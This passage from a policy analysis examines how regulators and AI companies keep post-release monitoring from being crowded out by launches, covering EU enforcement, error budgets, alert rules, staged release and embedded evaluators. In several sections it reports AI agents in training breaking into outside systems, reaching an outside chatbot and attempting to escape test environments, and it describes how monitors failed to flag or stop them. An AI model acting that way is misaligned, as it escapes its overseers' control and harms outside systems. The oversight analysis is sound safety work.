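On paper, the EU has the strongest inspection powers. The Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, which includes ChatGPT, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and demand explanations of how a system works. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. The AI Office can also evaluate general-purpose models itself, and a panel of independent scientists can formally alert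 it to systemic risks from those models.

| Regime | Before release | After release | How the authority mainly learns of a fault | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Conformity assessment, often by the provider itself | Monitoring and incident reports | Reports and complaints, with power to inspect | Main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, systemic-risk models | Evaluation and, under the Code, a model report | Continued risk assessment and incident reports | Company reports and scientists' alerts, with power to evaluate | In force |
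| California, SB 53 | Published framework and risk summary | Incident reports | Reports from companies, staff and the public | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety plans | Incident reports within 72 hours | Company reports and a state office's assessments | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal agencies, M-25-21 | Testing and impact assessment | Ongoing monitoring | Agencies' own checks and reports to OMB | In force |
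| CAISI and UK institute | Voluntary testing | Some voluntary testing | Its own tests | No legal duty on companies |

How much the AI Office uses these powers will depend on its staff. The Omnibus calls for "adequate" resources and a sufficient number of permanent experts, but gives no figure and leaves funding to the EU's ordinary budget process. In 2025 the Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists, many of whom did work other than enforcement. If 20 people inspected full-time and each inspection took four of them two months, they could complete about 30 inspections a year.

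The rules on costs also favour work before release. When a high-risk system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside assessment, the provider pays for it. After release, the AI Office can recover its costs only where it finds that a company has broken the rules. It must fund routine inspections that find no violation from its ordinary budget, which makes routine inspections harder to afford than responses to well-founded complaints. The FDA's user fees similarly favoured work before release in their first decade.

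The response to a complaint may also be slow. If a national authority suspects that a system under the AI Office's supervision breaks the law, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. By comparison, OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update within a week. By the time an investigation begins, a company may have replaced the version that caused the complaint, so investigators will depend on the company's records. The AI Office can order a company to preserve data, but only after it knows there is something to investigate.

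The AI Office can fine a company for breaking any applicable provision of the Act. It can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company resists an inspection or ignores an order. A company with annual turnover of €20 billion could owe about €2.7 million a day.

These laws are all too new to judge by their enforcement. As of December 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine model providers for only four months, and California's law is less than a year old. US officials have relied mainly on older powers to ask what happened after release. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children before and after deployment. The states that subpoenaed or sued OpenAI in 2026 relied largely on consumer protection law. Most of this was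 a fire-alarm response to reports of harm and lawsuits by families.

A regulator could monitor companies with less effort by collecting routine figures. Stein and Dunlop distinguish three kinds of information: which businesses build on a model, how people use it, and what harm follows. The new laws mostly require information about harm, and only for serious incidents. Stein and Dunlop note that Britain's statistics office already receives anonymised payment data from card companies, and suggest that AI companies could share usage data in a similar way. They also warn that government scanning of people's chats would threaten political freedom. Monthly counts of alerts raised, read and closed unread would reveal much less about users, and a regulator could use them to see whether a company's monitoring had dropped during a launch.

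## Arrangements that protect monitoring from launch pressure

Monthly counts could show that a company had neglected monitoring during a launch, but only after its staff had missed the alerts. The table lists six ways that companies and public bodies have tried or proposed to prevent such neglect.

| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved staff or computing power | Launches use up what monitoring needs | None, and people close to the best-known promise say the company broke it |
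| Independent authority to stop work | Managers with a deadline overrule safety staff | One well-documented case, too small to judge |
| Reviews set by the calendar | Nobody examines a system between launches | Too new in AI |
| Automatic triggers | People under pressure explain warnings away | Long use in software, mostly described by companies that favour them |
| Staged release and expiring approvals | One decision exposes every user indefinitely | Good reasons, and some costly failures where stages were missing |
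| Outside observers | A company overlooks or hides its own neglect | Too new in AI |

### Reserved capacity

If a company reserves staff or computing power for monitoring, a launch that overruns has to wait. If the managers in the earlier example reserve 30 of their team's 100 staff-weeks a quarter for monitoring, a launch that needs 95 staff-weeks gets 70 and leaves 25 for the next quarter. If new launch work then returns to 60 staff-weeks a quarter, the backlog shrinks to 15, then to 5, then to nothing. The team never comes near its tipping point because monitoring never drops. The overrun instead causes three quarters of late launches, which executives will notice.

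OpenAI made a promise of this kind in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over four years. The team researched future systems rather than monitoring products, so its history is only an analogy. But safety research, like monitoring, has no launch date, and a company in a hurry can postpone it just as easily.

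OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of its computing power, but half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never got close to that share (Kahn, 2024). The team's computing power came out of an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budget meetings. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left, in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Tech Brew reports that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

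OpenAI disputes part of this. In a 2024 letter to US senators, it wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it was keeping the commitment. The original announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. However, outsiders couldn't check either version because the pledge had no clear metric. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The pledge also covered only the computing power secured by July 2023, so if the company's total grew tenfold, a fifth of the original amount would be 2% of the new total.

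Launches may not have been the main reason for the refusals. Five of the sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman. Another source thought the shortage had existed from the start. The sources also said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share, and a reservation offers little protection when it depends on one person.

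A stronger commitment would state what the company is reserving for monitoring, how it measures the reserve, and who can release it. For example, an electricity supplier could reserve 30 staff-weeks a quarter for monitoring, require the board's written approval before anyone uses them for a launch, and publish each approval. Managers could comply and still weaken monitoring by reserving their least experienced staff, or by treating the reserve as a ceiling and refusing to add monitoring staff when the number of users doubles. Anthropic's reassignment of about 150 engineers, which began in April 2026, shows that a company can free up many staff when its leaders want to, but a one-off reassignment doesn't reserve staff for monitoring during the next launch.

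### Independent authority to stop work

NASA lost a second space shuttle on 1 February 2003, when Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during the launch 16 days earlier. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its findings that August. The findings are relevant to AI companies because the damage happened at launch and NASA then had about two weeks to examine it.

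NASA's rules required the managers in charge of Columbia's flight to meet every day, but they met only five times. Engineers tried to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but the managers did not pursue the requests. NASA was hurrying to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. After foam struck part of another shuttle in October 2002, the programme kept flying and let the deadline for analysing the problem slip past Columbia's launch. The board concluded that schedule pressure had affected decisions, and that managers discussing the foam strike during the flight were partly worried about its effect on later launches.

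This case of launches interfering with oversight is better documented than any that AI companies have published. It is still only one case, and the board couldn't establish how the same managers would have behaved without a schedule to meet.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to grant exceptions to them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. An AI company could copy most of this by giving a head of monitoring a budget from outside the product divisions and the power to decide which alerts are incidents and who may launch with a known fault.

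NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior specialists. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, changed the system so that engineers and safety staff at each NASA centre held the authority and could take disagreements up a separate line of management. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because parts of its tank could still shed foam. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged, and Discovery flew safely in July.

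The safety officials had a strong right to object, but they couldn't stop the launch if the administrator wanted to go ahead. That may be the best a single organisation can do, because someone at the top has to answer for both safety and schedule. The arrangement was still an improvement on 2003, when the engineers' worries never reached the people who could have acted on them.

The shuttle's later record can't show whether the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, then flew 22 more without losing a crew. Had the loss rate stayed the same, there would still have been about a 67% chance of 22 safe flights.

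An independent authority can also lose touch with the work. Specialists who never build anything depend on the builders for information, and the builders may come to see them as an obstacle. It helps if the authority controls something the builders need, such as permission to launch with a known fault.

### Reviews set by the calendar

A developer usually publishes a system card when it releases a model, but then has no set date for reassessing it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 2026, adds Risk Reports, which the company is to publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one model at its launch, a Risk Report assesses the risk from the company's models together with the protections around them. This schedule gives oversight a deadline, as launches already have, and people can see if it is missed.

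METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applies the same idea to several companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR looked at each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies were releasing. METR could disclose only the private information that the companies approved.

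Testing a model won't show whether launch work has crowded out monitoring by a company's staff, so it's important to look at the whole company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. For example, it matters whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds when they find something. A tester who receives the finished model shortly before release can't check either.

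A fixed reporting schedule doesn't remove the competition for staff. If a Risk Report is due on 1 June and a launch on 3 June, the same experts will have to work on both, and the report may suffer. A fault that appears just after one review can also persist for six months before the next. And a company can loosen a policy it wrote itself. Doing so quietly would be harder if outsiders expected a report every spring and autumn, but the company would be risking only its reputation.

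Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several METR reviews of the company's Risk Reports over the past year, so people outside the company read them. Finding out whether the reports protect monitoring would require comparing staff time spent on monitoring, or the number of unread alerts, before and after the company began writing them. A report could also slightly weaken monitoring if the people who write it would otherwise be reading alerts.

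### Automatic triggers

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training in summer 2026, after their models broke into outside systems. OpenAI stopped some of its work for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the pauses "a good first step" but wanted predictable, verifiable rules in place of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". One such rule is an automatic trigger, a condition for stopping that the company sets in advance, when nobody is under pressure.

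#### Error budgets

Engineers who run large internet services have for years used an error budget to decide when new features can be released. They set a target for how often the service should work, and the budget is the amount of failure that target allows. A target of 99.9%, for example, allows 43.2 minutes of failure over 30 days (0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60). The product team may release features as fast as it likes until failures use up the budget, at which point releases stop. Under a sample policy in Google's workbook on the subject, every change except urgent repairs and security fixes stops until the service meets its target again.

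The rule gives the product team a reason to be careful, because the team loses its next launch if the last one was careless. Without the rule, product staff want to release and operations staff want stability, so they argue about every launch. The rule also addresses a major cause of failures, since Google's engineers have estimated that about 70% of outages come from changes to a live system.

An AI company could set a monthly budget for bad answers and stop launches when it is exceeded. Suppose the electricity supplier's chatbot handles 200,000 conversations a month, and the supplier allows a wrong price in at most one in 1,000, or 200 a month. Staff read 2,000 conversations chosen at random and find five wrong prices, which suggests about 500 in the whole month, so the supplier stops its launches. But the high count may be due to chance. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, staff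 would still find five or more wrong prices in about 5% of months, so the supplier would stop launches unnecessarily about once every 19 months.

A harder problem is that a wrong answer counts against the budget only if someone finds it, whereas an outage is obvious. A budget based on reported faults would therefore reward a team for checking less. The supplier could avoid this by fixing the size of the sample and counting every unread conversation in it as a fault. Even then, the budget would cover only the faults the supplier had thought to define. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it could not have counted flattery against a budget.

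Most accounts of error budgets come from companies and engineers who recommend them. These accounts are good evidence that the rule is practical, but claims that it prevented outages are hard to check, and a team disciplined enough to obey a budget may have been reliable without one. The rule is usually weakest where it allows exceptions. A manager who has promised a feature to an important customer can call it urgent, or have the target lowered from 99.9% to 99.5%, which allows five times as much failure.

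#### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's rule for its most serious internal alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof and addresses the mistake of June 2026, when on-call staff let the evaluation continue.

Nolan describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI says teams are "expected to pause the activity", so people still have to carry it out. The difference mattered on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that someone was reviewing the alert within minutes, but that the run went on for about two and a half hours, and that OpenAI then revised its procedures for intervening. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automated safety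 switch failed to go off and staff had to shut the run down by hand.

Fast detection did not lead to a fast stop, and the reason depends on that alert's priority. If it had the highest priority, staff took about five times as long as the rule allows. If it had a lower priority, the rule did not apply, and the weakness was in how the software ranked the alert. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found other cases in which agents reached outside services and its monitoring did not rank the activity as severely as expected.

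Anthropic's software scans a model's actions as it works, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape the test environment, and ends the task before alerting a person, as Nolan explains. Because no one has to review the alert first, there is no delay and no temptation to wait. However, every false alarm also ends a task.

For some long tasks, OpenAI uses a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to examine it. The user can resume after a false alarm, so each mistake does little harm. However, the user wants the task finished and may resume too readily, so this arrangement suits ordinary slips better than serious violations.

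The number of false alarms will largely determine whether such rules last. Suppose a team gets 20 top-priority alerts a month, of which one is real. Staff can clear 15 of the 19 false ones within 30 minutes, so they pause work for the other five alerts. If each pause lasts four hours, the team loses 20 hours, or about 3% of the month. With ten times as many false alarms, it would pause 41 times and lose 164 hours, nearly a quarter of the month. Its managers would then have a good reason to make the monitor less sensitive, especially in the month before a launch.

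### Staged release and approvals that expire

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, watches what happens, then widens access in steps. This limits the harm if the launch review was mistaken. Suppose a fault harms one conversation in 100,000, and staff take four days to recognise and remove it, as OpenAI did with its flattering update. At 100 million conversations a day, a full release would result in 4,000 harmful conversations, while a first stage with 1% of the traffic would result in 40.

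The smaller stage also gives staff fewer harmful conversations to notice. If monitoring catches a fifth of them, staff see two a day instead of the 200 they would see in a full release, and may well dismiss them as unrelated. A company therefore needs to watch the first stage more closely than a full release, just when its launch team is busiest. A two-week stage also can't reveal harm that takes six months to develop.

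In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its Windows customers at once rather than in stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed. A first stage of 1% might have limited that to roughly 85,000. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its main software, but routine updates to the information the software uses to spot attacks, including the faulty one, went to everyone. It has since introduced stages for those updates too. OpenAI likewise expected the April 2025 update to be subtle. Companies tend to be careful with changes they consider large, so a rule about stages should also cover changes they consider small.

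A staged release protects users only from faults the company looks for at each stage. OpenAI first tried that update on a small number of users in an A/B test, but the test measured whether people liked the model, so it didn't stop the launch.

An approval that expires goes further, because the company must decide again after it has evidence from use. Normally, an approved system stays in use until somebody makes a case for withdrawing it. If the approval lapses after six months, somebody must make a case for keeping the system, and will need monitoring records that a team would not have if it had skipped monitoring during a launch. The European Union does this with medicines it approves early, on incomplete evidence. The conditional approval lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it.

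Banks offer a precedent for repeated checks on models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the models banks use to set prices and measure risk. They expected banks to monitor each model in use, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and review it at least once a year. They also wanted "effective challenge" from people with the incentives, competence and influence to question the model's builders. US supervisors have since become less demanding, and in October 2025 the OCC told smaller banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year.

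JPMorgan Chase's experience shows how such a system can fail. In January 2012 its reviewers quickly approved a new risk model for a trading unit that had been exceeding its risk limit. The new model roughly halved the measured risk, partly because of a spreadsheet error. The approval came with follow-up tasks, but the unit kept using the model without completing all of them. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year. If the approval had expired when the tasks fell due, the unit would have had to finish them or stop using the model.

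Expiry works only if someone is willing to let a popular product lapse. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users complained about losing it, so a chatbot company would probably be under heavy pressure to renew. Renewals also add to the review staff's workload. A company with 12 models and six-month approvals would face 24 renewals a year on top of its launches, and its reviewers might soon approve them without reading much. Having fewer models or giving low-risk products longer approvals would reduce the load.

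### Outside observers

When a company neglects monitoring, its managers may not notice, and they have little reason to tell anyone if they do. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits.

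Vadlamani and colleagues explain why access matters. A company's own teams can usually see everything, including training data and the inside of a model. Trusted outside auditors typically get partial access, while independent researchers and users can only enter inputs and see the outputs. Embedded evaluators are meant to see nearly as much as the company's own teams without answering to its managers.

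Anthropic started first, in October, when it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, except for limited redactions of information such as customer data. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

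Accenture is a less obvious choice because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should do this work while having other significant business with the company being evaluated. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out holding equity in that company. Accenture may still do good work, but readers will reasonably discount a favourable finding. Independence has a drawback for METR too, because nonprofits in Anthropic's pilots would have to find their own funding.

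OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November, but they grant less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months "with scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, looking among other things for failures that the company's own monitors missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that access based on what each assessment needs falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI may intend to widen access after this first phase.

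One of the conditions he quotes bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The condition matters a lot for questions about attention, because an assessor could see from records how many alerts staff closed, but probably only the staff could explain that they had closed them quickly because of a launch.

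Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three of them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), reposted from CNBC. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, evaluators who depend on candid staff now have a harder job there.

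OpenAI's first assessments also focus on models during training and internal use. That is sensible after a summer when the worst incidents came from models under test. But the assessments leave out most of the ongoing oversight after launch, such as how a company handles a complaint about a chatbot it has sold for a year. The same evaluators could examine this if a company asked them to or let them choose what to assess.

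Outside evaluators need an agreed standard as well as access. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. They used different definitions of fairness, so the same data supported both conclusions. An evaluator who called a company's monitoring "inadequate" could start a similar dispute unless the company had already said how many alerts it planned to read and how quickly.

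Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Influence is the hardest of these to secure, since evaluators can publish a finding but the company decides whether to delay a launch because of it.

### Slower fixes and more paperwork

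Each of these arrangements takes up someone's time, and some can delay safety work. When OpenAI tightened security on its research systems in August 2026, it kept many tasks paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the pause had affected some of that work too.

Repairs raise a similar difficulty. Vadlamani and colleagues note that faults in a released system need correcting quickly, which often rules out retraining the whole model. Requiring a full launch review for every repair leaves users with the fault for longer. But exempting repairs will tempt staff to describe other changes as repairs, and even a genuine repair can do damage. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround they thought they no longer needed and exposed a deeper bug. A short review before the repair and a full one within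 two weeks would be a reasonable compromise.

Paperwork also takes attention from monitoring, though less obviously. It is easier to check Risk Reports, renewal files and sampling records than to check whether somebody read a conversation carefully, so the multitask model predicts that staff who answer for both will put the documents first. A company could partly correct for this by judging its monitoring on how many planted faults the reviewers find, because that number is much harder to raise by filling in forms.

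### A separate unit or the launch team

Most of these arrangements assume that someone other than the launch team does the monitoring. A separate unit has no launch of its own, so it is less tempted to put a deadline ahead of monitoring. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also supports separating work that is easy to measure from work that isn't. The weakness of a separate unit is its lack of influence. The FDA's safety office could find a dangerous drug but had to persuade the office that had approved it to act, and a monitoring unit at an AI company may have to persuade engineers who have already moved on to the next model.

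The alternative is to make the people who launch a system look after it. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, described this in 2006 as "you build it, you run it". Developers who are woken when their own systems fail learn from their mistakes, and they can repair a fault without first explaining it to anyone else. But those developers will soon have another launch, which will compete with monitoring for their attention. They may also be slow to admit that something is a harm if nobody complains about it.

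Surveys of people who work in software, reported in *Accelerate* (2018) by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, provide some evidence on the closely related question of who should approve changes. Organisations that needed approval from an outside manager or board were slower to release changes and to recover from failures than other organisations, and their changes failed about as often. This counts against adding a distant committee to every release. However, the respondents reported their own performance, organisations with riskier systems may have been more likely to require approval, and the failures were mostly ones that staff notice at once. The result is therefore a poor guide to harms that take months to surface, for which the case for a separate unit is strongest.

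Google's reliability engineers run services that other teams build, but they aim to spend no more than half their time on day-to-day operations. When a service takes more than that, they send the extra work back to the team that built it. An AI company could do the same with alerts. If a new feature for nurses doubled the number of flagged conversations, the monitoring unit would keep reading its usual number and the launch team would have to read the rest. The launch team would then have less time for its next launch until it reduced the number of flags the feature produced. Because the launch team might be tempted to dismiss flags too easily, the monitoring unit would need to recheck a random sample of those it dismissed.
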